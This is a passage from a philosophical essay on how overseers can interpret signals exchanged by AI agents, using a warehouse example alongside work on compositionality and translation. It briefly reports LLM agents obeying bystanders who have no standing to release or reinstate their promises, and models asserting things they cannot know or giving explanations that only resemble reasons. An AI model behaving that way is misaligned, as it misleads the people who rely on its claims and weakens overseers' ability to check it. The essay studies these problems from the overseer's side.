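| m2, q, c | Withdrawn | No longer at issue | Goes |

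So m2 is now connected to other signals. It can be challenged, sending it again answers the challenge, and sending c withdraws the claim.

Suppose the camera agent also sends the signal c without being asked, when someone walks into the aisle just after m1 and the cart still has time to stop. Then c makes the cart go if it follows m2 and stop if it follows m1. In both cases, c simply cancels the camera agent's previous signal. This role would be hard to see in a log that listed each signal separately, because c would occur sometimes with clear aisles and sometimes with people in them, and its vector would be hard to interpret. The natural gloss for c is "I take that back", which describes its effect on another signal rather than the state of the aisle.

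A sceptic can answer that we have only made the signals longer. We could treat "m2, q, c" as one signal for a clear aisle with glare, and a table with a row for each sequence would predict everything. That table would be enough for agents that had memorised the sequences, but if the agents had learned a general rule, it would leave out the rule.

If the designers added a third signal, m3, an agent with a general rule would know at once what c does after m3, while an agent with memorised sequences would have to learn it.

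Even a general rule gives m2 only a limited inferential role. It doesn't determine whether m2 means "spill or person" or "not clear". To determine that, the agents would need a signal that excludes a spill, and a response that they make only when that signal occurs together with m2.

The equilibrium also does not require either agent to keep score. The table records how an observer might treat the agents, but the payoffs explain their behaviour equally well without it. An overseer could test whether the cart keeps score by sending it m2 and then m1, with no c in between. A cart that treated the two signals as incompatible should ask again. But this sequence never came up in training, so the cart had no incentive to learn that response and might obey the later signal.

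### Language models that give reasons

Agents built on language models can do much more than send q and c. They can offer reasons, answer objections and retract claims. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) considers Brandom's theory as a foundation for understanding such models, in place of the usual view that ties a word's meaning to the words around it. The dispute is now about norms, because the parrot argument has little force against a model that readily goes from "scarlet" to "red" to "coloured".

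Leighton calls language models norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible, meaning that they track linguistic norms and adjust to correction but do not own commitments or bear accountability for them. Leighton fears that confusing the two will let developers and deployers avoid answering for harm their systems cause. Sambrotta is more critical and calls the models' outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitments that an assertion involves.

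*Asymmetric Communication* goes further and makes participation depend on an agent's position in a practice. An agent can undertake a commitment only if it belongs to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it, and no behaviour, however sophisticated, can prove that it belongs. On this view, conventions that arise among interacting models are only stable patterns until people adopt them as norms. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. The view is consistent but of limited use for predicting how agents behave, because two agents with the same position could respond very differently to a challenge.

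Experiments can at least show how well models keep track of commitments. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated workplace and tested whether they knew who could release them from a promise. Normally only the person who received the promise can do so. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. The models stopped deferring to the wrong people when given the rule about who has standing, and agents could track their promises in a ledger of their own. So the models could use the norm when it was given to them, but did not reliably apply it unprompted.

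Entitlement is a separate problem. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model with no access to a calendar generates the claim that a meeting is at 3 p.m., which implies that it is in a position to know. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that readers may then use such a claim as a premise, so that their further conclusions also lack justification. The same could happen among agents. Suppose a cart plans a route around a hazard that the camera agent only guessed at, and a third agent reschedules deliveries to fit. The schedule may look well supported although no agent ever had good evidence of a hazard.

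An overseer can also ask a model for its reasons. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, uses Brandom's standard to ask whether a model's explanations are reasons or only resemble them. Suppose the warehouse's camera agent is built on a language model and explains m2 by citing a puddle beside the shelves. The overseer could tell it that the "puddle" is a reflection. If the agent stands by m2 and gives no other reason, the puddle was probably not what supported the signal. If it withdraws m2, that is some evidence that the puddle did support it, although a model that yields to any objection would also withdraw m2. The overseer should therefore also try an irrelevant objection, such as that the shelves are blue, to see whether the agent withdraws m2 then too.

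### An overseer who keeps score

By this standard, an overseer who understands m2 in the extended game knows that it excludes a clear aisle, that it licenses the cart to stop, that q challenges it and that c withdraws it. They also know that a second look would settle a challenge. The log has to record which earlier signal each c cancelled. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) similarly counts appropriate logs and answerability among the norms of accountability.

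In the original game, the cart cannot challenge m2, but the overseer can, by walking to the aisle to check. The overseer can also use m2 as a premise, for example to conclude that a delivery will be late. The camera agent can't defend its signal, but the overseer may be entitled to rely on it because the agent is reliable. In that case, m2 has an inferential role in the overseer's reasoning, as the parrot's "That's red" can have in ours.

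A standard objection is that if every inference counts towards meaning, people with different beliefs draw different conclusions from a signal and so mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes how this conflicts with the ordinary idea that word meanings are stable and largely shared. A daytime overseer who sees m2 thinks a person is as likely as a spill, while a night overseer expects a spill. Under strict holism, the meaning of m2 would therefore change when one handed over to the other.

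Theorists could try to count only some inferences as fixing an expression's meaning, but W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates these from inferences that merely reflect beliefs about the world. Eric Lormand suggested instead that each symbol has several meanings, so that people can share some of them. Margolis and Laurence reply that these several meanings would be unstable for much the same reason as single meanings.

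Jackman (1999) argues in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* that the objection applies to a claim that holists need not accept. Meaning can depend on all of someone's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* explain that the function from use to meaning need not be one-to-one, so different patterns of use can yield the same meaning. An average, for example, depends on every number in a list, but two different lists can have the same average. This reply removes the contradiction, but we still have to specify the function to tell whether two overseers mean the same thing by m2.

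The two overseers may not need that. They can hand over a shift if they agree on what m2 excludes, what the cart may do and how to challenge the signal, and if each knows that the other expects different hazards. The night overseer can then conclude from "We had forty m2s today" that there were probably about twenty people in the aisle, although the same report about a night shift would suggest one or two.

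## Knowing whole signals and knowing their parts

In the extended warehouse game, an agent that had memorised every sequence of signals would behave just like one with a general rule for c, until the designers added a new signal. The philosopher Gareth Evans examined this kind of difference in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language so small that a speaker could learn it either way.

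### A hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names and ten predicates (expressions such as "is bald"). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If the name a stands for John and the predicate F applies to anyone who is bald, the sentence that joins them means that John is bald.

A theorist can specify these meanings with a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. A shorter theory has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates, and a rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to what its name stands for. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we can't tell which one a speaker knows by asking what the sentences mean.

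Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the speaker has internal states that correspond to its axioms and cause the speaker's reactions. A speaker who knows the list has 100 such states, while one who knows the parts has 20, each of which helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. According to Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), Evans thought that neuroscientific evidence would eventually show which theory a speaker knows, but that learning and forgetting already provide strong evidence.

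Ten well-chosen sentences contain every name and every predicate. Someone who learned the parts from those ten could understand the other 90 at first hearing, while someone learning a list would need to learn each of the 90 separately. A speaker who knows the parts and forgets one name loses the ten sentences that contain it. If a speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten shared a name or a predicate would be about 1 in 866 billion.

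Philosophers use similar evidence to argue that natural languages are compositional, meaning that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) points out that people understand long sentences they have never encountered, but can't understand an unfamiliar word like "lugubrious" until someone explains it. And people who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake".

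### Is it a difference in understanding?

Evans thought that speakers know the axioms of the parts theory tacitly but do not believe them. He compared them with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous might also keep it from their children or feed it to an enemy, but the rat can only avoid it. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is similarly limited, because it only helps a speaker use the language.

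Wright objects that Evans's evidence doesn't favour the parts theory over the list. We could keep the list and add that a single brain state helps to cause the speaker's grasp of all ten sentences containing the name a. This would explain the patterns of learning and loss without any axiom about what a means. Wright also points out that the parts theory has 21 axioms, while Evans requires only 20 states. The extra axiom is the rule for combining names and predicates. The theory would be useless without it, but no separate state corresponds to it.

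The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes Martin Davies's example of a speaker who would mislead anyone who relied on patterns of loss. The speaker stores 100 separate sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. When a nutrient fails to reach part of the grid, the speaker can lose all the sentences with a certain name, although no cell stores the meaning of that name. Davies therefore added a test of revision, based on how a speaker's understanding of other sentences changes when the speaker corrects a mistake. According to the post, this probably doesn't solve the problem, because some other mechanism might imitate that pattern too. The post concludes that tacit knowledge of this kind "isn't any form of knowledge", since speakers need not grasp the axioms and can't use them as reasons.

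Wright would rather treat a theory of meaning like a program for a homing pigeon. The program shows how a creature could get home using what it senses. Scientists can then ask whether real pigeons embody it, without expecting one brain state for each line of the program. Miller (1997) argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this alternative presupposes the account Evans and Davies gave.

Whether or not we call it knowledge, the difference affects what speakers can do. Suppose two speakers have learned all 100 sentences, but only one knows the parts. They will agree about every sentence, but if a cough drowns out the predicate, only the one who knows the parts can be relied on to realise that the sentence was about John. The objection is weaker still for an overseer with a written table of parts. The overseer can put this knowledge to many uses, as Wright says of explicit knowledge of axioms, so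 it isn't like the rat's aversion.

### Replacing "red" with "rouge"

Researchers have applied the test of loss to model agents in Jeffrey Barrett's game with two senders and one receiver. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, illustrates the game with a professor who is equally likely to wear a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. Sender A signals the garment and sender B signals the colour. The receiver sees both signals and chooses one of four acts, each right for one outfit. All three agents earn 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise.

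Once the agents have learned a perfect protocol, the signals "dress" and "red" each fit two outfits, but together they identify the red dress. LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that the receiver understands neither part, although it appears that it must understand both.

Suppose sender B starts sending an unfamiliar signal, "rouge", whenever it would have sent "red", while sender A still uses "dress" as before. A receiver who understood "dress" would know that the outfit was a dress, even without knowing its colour. Likewise, someone who knows "the book" but not "put down" can tell that "put down the book" has something to do with the book.

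The standard receiver in these models has an urn for each *pair* of signals. It has no urn for "dress" with "rouge", so it starts a new one, in which all four acts are equally likely, and loses what it had learned about "dress". LaCroix concludes that the signals are compositional for the senders, while the receiver treats each pair as a single unit.

We can calculate the loss from the information each pair carries about the receiver's act, using the same measure as for m2. Before the change, each pair raises the probability of one act from 1/4 to 1, so it carries log2(1 / (1/4)) = 2 bits. After the change, all four acts are equally likely when the standard receiver receives "dress" with "rouge", so the pair carries 0 bits. A receiver who still understood "dress" would choose between two acts with a probability of 1/2 each, so the pair would carry log2((1/2) / (1/4)) = 1 bit.

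| Pair of signals | Before | After, if the receiver knows only pairs | After, if it knows the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress, red (then "rouge") | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Dress, blue | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Suit, red (then "rouge") | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Suit, blue | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

The four pairs are equally common, so the average loss is 1 bit for a receiver that knows only pairs and half a bit for one that knows the parts. Freeborn simulated both kinds of receiver and replaced "red" at turn 50,000. The standard receiver, which knows only pairs, lost almost 1 bit, and the one that learned from the parts lost almost half a bit. The losses were probably a little smaller than calculated because the agents had not quite reached 2 bits by then.

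Before the change, both receivers would be right in every round, so nobody could tell them apart by their success. After it, the standard receiver would be right in 5/8 of rounds and the other in 3/4.

LaCroix takes the argument to show that stringing signals together cannot by itself produce compositional communication. For the models that do produce it, LaCroix credits executive agents, which learn to direct the basic senders and receivers. Freeborn agrees about the standard receiver but blames its design, because a learner with one urn for each pair has nowhere to store anything about "dress".

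### Two receivers that learn from parts

Freeborn's "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each of the single signals "dress", "suit", "red" and "blue". When it correctly chooses the red dress, it adds a ball for that act to the "dress" urn and another to the "red" urn.

Suppose it has done this 10,000 times for each outfit. Ignoring the few balls it started with, the two relevant urns contain:

| Urn | Red dress | Blue dress | Red suit | Blue suit |
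|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dress" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

If the receiver mixed the balls and drew one at random, as urn learners usually do, it would choose the red dress only half the time, and the blue dress and the red suit a quarter of the time each. More training wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

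The right act has the most balls, so the receiver needs a choice rule that favours the leader more strongly. Freeborn uses the softmax function. If x is the number of balls for an act, the receiver chooses that act with probability

exp(x/T) / Σ exp(x′/T),

where the sum covers all four acts and T, the "temperature", determines how sharply the rule favours the leader. With T = 2,000, the receiver in the example would choose the red dress 98.7% of the time. If it received "dress" with "rouge", it would have only the "dress" urn to go on and would choose each of the two dresses about half the time. Freeborn points out that this receiver amounts to a very simple neural network, with four inputs and four outputs.

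The "generalist" receiver records which acts succeeded with each single signal and each pair of signals. It normally chooses an act using its record for the whole pair, so it doesn't need a sharpened rule, and it learns a signaling system as often as the standard receiver does. But it has no record for a pair that includes "rouge", so Freeborn has to specify how it treats new signals. If it gives every act an equal chance, it loses almost 1 bit, like the standard receiver. If it assumes that "rouge" is independent of everything it has learned about "dress", it loses almost half a bit.

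The two versions of the generalist had learned the same things about "dress" before the change. The replacement test therefore measures whether a receiver uses its knowledge of the parts, so a loss of 1 bit doesn't prove that the receiver lacks that knowledge.

Passing the test doesn't prove much about how a receiver stores its knowledge either. A receiver could store only a list of pairs and, when it gets an unfamiliar pair, choose at random between the listed pairs that share a signal with it. It would lose half a bit of information. Davies's grid of memory cells presents the same difficulty.

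### Cancelling and recombining

Freeborn answers the possible objection that the solution is built into the receivers by saying that they are more general learners than the standard one, and that they could learn other ways of combining signals, including "one or the other but not both". The second claim is true of the generalist but not of the minimalist.

The cancelling signal c in the warehouse shows why. Suppose a cart should go on m1 alone and on m2 followed by c, and stop on m2 alone and on m1 followed by c. A minimalist cart would have urns for m1, m2, c and the absence of c. Each urn gives going some lead over stopping, which may be negative, and the cart adds up the leads from the two urns that apply. The total must be positive for both "m1, no c" and "m2, c", which together use all four urns, so the four leads must add up to more than zero. The total must be negative for both "m2,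 no c" and "m1, c", which also use all four urns, so the same leads must add up to less than zero. No set of balls can satisfy both conditions. A sharper choice rule doesn't help, because it only exaggerates the existing lead.

Agents can learn to use a signal that reverses another if they have a way to process it. In *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) gave urn learners the ability to switch to the opposite of a state and let them learn which signal should trigger it. Without negation, the agents could succeed at most half the time. The average peak success rate was 93% with eight states and two agents, and 84% with 16 states and five agents. Todd and colleagues report that neural networks also learned simple rules for negation. The urn learners did not have to discover what negation does, so their success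 shows only that they could agree on a signal for it.

Evans's other test, understanding new combinations, is harder for Freeborn's receivers. Suppose the professor never wore a blue suit during training. The minimalist's "suit" urn would be full of balls for the red suit, and its "blue" urn full of balls for the blue dress. On first receiving "suit" with "blue", it would almost always choose one of those two outfits and be wrong. The standard receiver would guess among all four acts and be right a quarter of the time.

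The minimalist fails because its urns contain votes for complete outfits. To choose a blue suit without ever having been rewarded for it, a receiver would have to combine the garment from one signal with the colour from the other. So a receiver can make sense of a damaged signal and still not understand a new combination.

### Two tables for one log

Suppose a larger warehouse has ten aisles, each in one of ten conditions. The camera agent sends two-part signals, and the log contains 90 of the 100 possible combinations. One overseer compiles a table with 90 rows, one for each signal. Another notices that the first part always goes with the aisle and the second with its condition, and writes down 20 glosses and a rule for combining them. Both accounts are correct for every signal in the log.

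If the camera agent then sends one of the missing combinations, the overseer with 90 rows will not find it in their table. The other overseer can read it as, say, "smoke in aisle 7", although the log has no record of smoke there. Unlike the minimalist receiver, this overseer can combine "smoke" and "aisle 7" because they already speak English. If interference destroys the second part of the signal, they still know that it concerns aisle 7. The overseer with 90 rows could learn this by searching their table for signals that begin the same way, but would then be compiling part of the other overseer's table.

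The shorter table is also riskier, because the other ten rows may be irregular even if ninety are regular. Someone who knew only the words "hot" and "dog" would misunderstand "hot dog". The overseer should test some of the missing combinations in a simulator before relying on the rule.

Some codes also have parts that are hard to put into English. The game with four outfits has 24 possible codes, one for each way to match the four pairs of signals to the outfits. In eight of them, one sender signals the garment and the other the colour. In the remaining 16, one of the senders uses the same signal for a red dress and a blue suit. All 24 codes carry 2 bits and would give the same results in the replacement test, because the payoffs don't favour grouping outfits by garment or colour over any other grouping. An overseer might therefore find that a code has separable parts but have no short description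 for some of them.

An overseer with a correct table of the sender's parts may still be unable to predict what the receiver will do. Suppose a cart in the larger warehouse learns like the standard receiver, and the second part of "smoke in aisle 7" arrives garbled. The cart has never received this pair before, so it acts as if it had learned nothing about aisle 7. The overseer, who knows from the first part that the signal concerns aisle 7, might wrongly expect the cart to keep away from it. To predict the cart's response, the overseer would have to garble each part in turn and see what the cart does.

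People do not seem to have the standard receiver's problem. Freeborn cites experiments in which people playing signaling games developed codes with reusable parts and applied them to new combinations. The simulations show what follows from certain learning rules in a game with four states, so they are not evidence that people learn signals as whole units.

They don't show what a large network will do either. Such a network doesn't keep separate urns for pairs or parts, and it may respond systematically to some combinations but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether language models process sentences compositionally. If they don't, people's ability to understand new sentences is weaker evidence that people process them compositionally, because the models handle new sentences too. An overseer can still run the replacement test on a cart built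 on a language model, but would need a made-up word, because the model has already learned what "rouge" means.

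## Whether a correct decoding table amounts to understanding

In the larger warehouse, one overseer had a table with 90 rows and another had 20 glosses and a rule. Both tables were correct in the sense that every gloss fitted every round in the log. An overseer often needs more than that, and even someone whose table has no mistakes at all may not understand the signals.

### Four senses of "correct"

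A decoding table can be correct in at least four senses:

1. **On the signals observed.** Each gloss fits every logged round in which the signal occurred.
2. **Over the training distribution.** Each gloss would also fit the rounds that the log happened to miss, provided they are of the kinds that come up in training.
3. **In new situations.** Each gloss would still fit if, say, a pallet fell into the aisle.
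4. **About meaning.** Each gloss gives what the signal means, and not just something that goes with it.

A table can pass the first test by luck and still fail the second. Suppose glare makes the camera agent send m2 for 2% of clear aisles, which is 1% of all rounds. A log of 100 rounds then has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The gloss "spill or person" would be right for every use of m2 in that log, but wrong for one use in 51 over the training distribution.

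Even without glare, several tables pass both tests. Suppose that in training every spill and every person appeared in the camera's image as a dark shape, and nothing else did. Four glosses for m2 then fit every round, but they lead an overseer to expect different signals in new scenes:

| Gloss for m2 | Training rounds | Pallet of pale wood | Shadow on an empty floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill or person | All fit | m1 | m1 |
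| Not clear | All fit | m2 | m1 |
| Dark shape in the image | All fit | m1 | m2 |
| The cart is about to stop | All fit | No prediction | No prediction |

The overseer can separate the first three readings of m2 by showing the camera agent pictures. Suppose the agent sends m1 for the pallet and m2 for the shadow. Only "dark shape" fits both signals, but it may still not be what m2 means. On the functional accounts, m2 is about people, and perhaps spills, so it is false when the agent sends it in response to a shadow. On Horwich's account, the agent's response to dark shapes explains its use of m2, so "dark shape" could also be the meaning.

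A decoding table that predicts an agent's signals perfectly may still be wrong about what they mean, and a correct account of what they mean won't predict when the agent sends them falsely.

### Rules found by an algorithm

Researchers have begun to automate the making of such tables. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that looks for links between agents' signals and the attributes of the images they are about. It has four steps:

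1. Sort the signals by the value of one attribute, such as whether both shapes in the image are filled in.
2. Within each group, find the positions that hold the same symbol in every signal.
3. If several positions do this together, record the combination.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group, since they distinguish nothing.

They applied it to populations of ten senders and ten receivers that had learned to pick out a target image. In one set of images, each picture showed two shapes in some spatial relation, with 100 possible combinations. The senders in one population used ten-symbol signals in which seven positions never changed. The algorithm found rules for the other three positions. When one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle, for example, all three held the same symbol, so an observer could learn that both shapes were filled but not which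 was which.

The algorithm found no rule for the spatial relation. The signals may still have carried information about it, because the algorithm records only symbols that never vary within a group. A symbol that appeared in 90% of signals about one relation and 10% of signals about another would be very informative but would yield no rule. However, the receivers found the right image only 23.5% of the time, so the relation may have been missing from the signals.

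Before the analysis, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped as outliers any signals that made up less than 15% of a sender's signals for a given combination. In the warehouse, the same step would delete every false alarm caused by glare. The resulting table would pair clear aisles only with m1, so it would be wrong even for the signals observed. If the false alarms were kept, the signal for clear aisles would no longer be constant, and the algorithm would find no rule for clear aisles.

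A second set of images contained photographs of people, animals and round objects. The receivers were right 94–95% of the time, but photographs with similar listed attributes did not tend to get similar signals. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, including one that linked a long sequence to skateboarding. The agents were evidently succeeding in ways that the listed attributes mostly did not capture. Such an algorithm can only find rules about attributes that somebody has listed, so the partition problem becomes a practical one for the overseer.

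Vanderplaetse and colleagues say that the rules let an observer work out which signal a sender will use for a given image, but they report no test on held-out signals. Their results therefore apply only to the first sense of "correct".

### Translation without paired texts

Andreas and colleagues needed records of people playing the agents' game to build their belief-matching dictionary. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate agents' signals without such records. In their game, the sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver has to pick out the photograph from ten. A translation system then receives a collection of the agents' signals and a collection of English captions, without labels showing which caption goes with which signal.

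The system first learns English and then adapts to the signals. After that, it practises translating a signal into English and back, adjusting itself until it recovers the original signal. It also learns to restore scrambled sentences.

A simple case shows how translation could work without any pairs. Suppose an overseer has lost all records of the aisle and has only a list of signals, plus written reports by staff in similar warehouses. By day, half the signals are m1 and half are m2, while half the reports read "clear" and half "not clear", so both ways of matching them fit equally well. On the night shift, 74% of signals are m1 and 74% of reports read "clear", so only matching m1 with "clear" fits. However, if the reports came from a busier warehouse where 74% of them read "not clear", the same reasoning would reverse the two glosses in the table.

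Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, prove for two simplified models of language that the translation error rate falls as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more common ground. A code with two signals is therefore about the worst case for unsupervised translation.

Levy and colleagues trained agents on four versions of the game, which differed in the nine wrong photographs. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference text. They compared each translation with the photograph's five captions and counted the best match.

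| Wrong photographs | Receiver correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| From the same broad class, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| From the same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Untrained agents, for comparison | 13.6% | 0.07 |

As a check, the researchers used the same method to translate Chinese captions into English and got a score of 5.65, though from a much smaller collection of text. They also measured how well each translation fitted the photograph itself. Translations from the best version of the game scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' signals. Their improvement over the untrained agents was less than a third of what real captions achieved.

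The translations are in fluent English even when they are wrong. For a photograph of a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal, the translation described a child on the bed. Others described a red and white bus as blue and white, and mentioned a mouse with a laptop when the picture had none. In the Chinese test, two zebras were translated as a herd of elephants. The published examples of agents' signals come from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are probably worse.

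Translating a signal into English and back cannot expose a consistent swap of meanings. If the system turned the signal for dogs into "child" and "child" back into the signal for dogs, the original would return every time. Only the wider patterns of English text can provide evidence against the swap, which is why it matters so much that the text and the signals cover the same things. Levy and colleagues had an unusual amount of this overlap, because their captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. An overseer will rarely have a large body of English about exactly what the agents are dealing with.

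The version with photographs from a single category gives reason to doubt that the translations capture what the signals mean. One translation reads "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field." This may be true of the photograph, but it would hardly help anyone choose among ten photographs of sheep, yet the receivers in this version chose correctly 70.5% of the time. Levy and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and the size of objects. Captions seldom mention these, so a system that has learned to write captions will tend to describe the picture as a person might and leave out what the receiver used.

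One check proposed for future work is to translate each signal into English and back, then test whether the receiver can still use it. If the receiver's success rate fell to 10%, which is chance, the translation would have lost everything the receiver needed. Success would be harder to interpret, because a translation that consistently swapped "dogs" and "children" would also pass.

The experiment also provides little evidence about new signals, because between 93% and 99% of the signals sent for the new test photographs had already occurred in training. An overseer could not expect to reuse a table after retraining, either. When the researchers trained new agents on the same version of the game, the photographs whose signals had translated well before were no more likely than others to translate well again.

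A shorter table with one gloss for each signal would have its own problems. In a separate experiment, Levy and colleagues used only photographs that contained a single kind of object. For a third of the signals, no broad class accounted for more than half of the photographs, so a gloss naming a broad class would have been wrong at least as often as right.

### Is there one correct table?

Better tests would eliminate many wrong tables, but W. V. Quine argued that more than one would pass every possible test. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

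The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing to a rabbit's ear and foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The words the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the answer would be yes on both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that we can't discover it.

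Noam Chomsky objected that in every science, the evidence fits more than one theory, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different, because once we settle on a theory of nature, we take the facts about trees as settled too, but even the whole truth about nature would leave the choice between translations open. This reply depends on his view that only facts about behaviour are relevant to meaning, so someone who thinks a speaker's inner states also count can reject it.

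Quine's rival translations are less worrying for an overseer than the ones in the table of four glosses. An overseer would send help to the same aisle on the same occasions whether the signal was read as "person" or "undetached part of a person", whereas "spill or person" and "not clear" lead to different expectations about a pallet. In a passage included in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine treated translation as a matter of "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". He judged manuals by how well they helped people communicate. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that there is probably not very much of it.

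There is one practical danger, which is mixing two good tables. Quine's student Donald Davidson pointed out that "Rome" could refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome if "is a city in Italy" were true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence would be true or false exactly as before. We can do the same with the two-part signal for smoke in aisle 7:

| | First part | Second part | Whole signal |
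|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | Aisle 7 | Has smoke in it | Smoke in aisle 7 |
| Table B | Aisle 8 | Comes just after an aisle with smoke in it | Smoke in aisle 7 |

Each table gives the right result, but an overseer who took the first part from table B and the second from table A would send help to aisle 8. Davidson compared choosing between such tables to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is harmless as long as people keep to one scale.

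### Charity, code and payoffs

Davidson found a second kind of indeterminacy, which affects whether signals are true. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can interpret her as meaning green and being right, or as meaning blue and being wrong. What people say depends on what they believe and what their words mean, so an interpreter has to assume something about one to work out the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as possible, usually by attributing beliefs that are reasonable in the circumstances.

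The camera agent's use of m2 in glare presents the same choice. Either m2 means "hazard" and the agent is mistaken, or it means "hazard or glare" and the agent is right. Charitable interpretation does not always mean choosing the reading that makes the signal true, because a mistake can be easier to understand than a true signal that serves no purpose. Stopping for a clear aisle lowers both agents' payoffs, so there would be no point in using the same signal for glare and hazards, and it makes more sense to call the use of m2 in glare a mistake.

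Applying the principle of charity here means treating the camera agent as if it were trying to maximise the payoff. People have beliefs and aims that an interpreter can get right or wrong, but the agent may have neither. If so, charity gives the overseer a convenient way to describe the agent but no further evidence about what m2 means.

David Lewis asked how much an interpreter could work out about a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. An overseer with the agents' code, trained weights and payoffs is in a similar position. Lewis proposed six constraints on a good interpretation. Several concern Karl's beliefs, desires and honesty, so it is unclear how to apply them to the camera agent. Another, which applies to any code, requires the assigned meanings to be simple and to follow systematically from a finite set of principles. This rules out a reading such as "hazard until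 next June, and clear aisle afterwards".

The weights determine a signal for every image, so in principle they determine which tables are correct about new images, but they do not settle whether m2 is about the image or the aisle. If someone held a photograph of a spill in front of the lens, the agent would send m2 as it would for a real spill. Quine based translation on the stimulation of a speaker's senses, which here would be the pattern of pixels. Davidson based interpretation on the objects and events that people talk about, which would make m2 about the aisle. The payoffs are a reason to prefer Davidson's choice, because they depend on what is in the aisle and not on what the image looks like.

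The code and payoffs together therefore rule out most of the decoding tables an overseer would have reason to fear. Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy always to remain, such as whether a word refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. He thought that if interpretations meeting all his constraints still differed radically, we had not yet found all the constraints. But more data about the warehouse wouldn't resolve the dispute between the accounts of meaning in earlier sections, because those accounts disagree about which facts matter.

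### The man with the rulebook

Suppose now that an overseer has a table that is correct in all four senses. John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), seems to show that this would not be enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the book tells him which Chinese characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The argument runs as follows:

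1. The man can follow the rulebook so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. The rulebook offers him nothing more that would make him understand it.
4. So having correct rules for using symbols is not enough for understanding them.

Searle's critics mostly grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system, including the book and his notes, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

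The overseer's case differs at the third premise because a decoding table connects m2 with words the overseer already understands, whereas the rulebook connects Chinese characters only with other Chinese characters. After looking up m2 and finding "spill or person", the overseer can wonder who is in the aisle, doubt the signal or go and look. The man in the room cannot do any of this because he does not know what the characters are about. Searle drew the same contrast by having the man also answer questions in English, which he understands.

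The person in the warehouse most like Searle's operator is the overseer who took the cart's place and learned the right responses from the payoffs alone.

### What the target language contributes

Michael Dummett made a related objection to translation manuals in the 1970s. Someone can learn from a manual that expressions in two languages mean the same without learning what either expression means. For example, a person who speaks neither German nor French can read that "der Schnee" is German for "la neige" and still not know that the words are about snow. So a manual helps only those who already understand the language it translates into.

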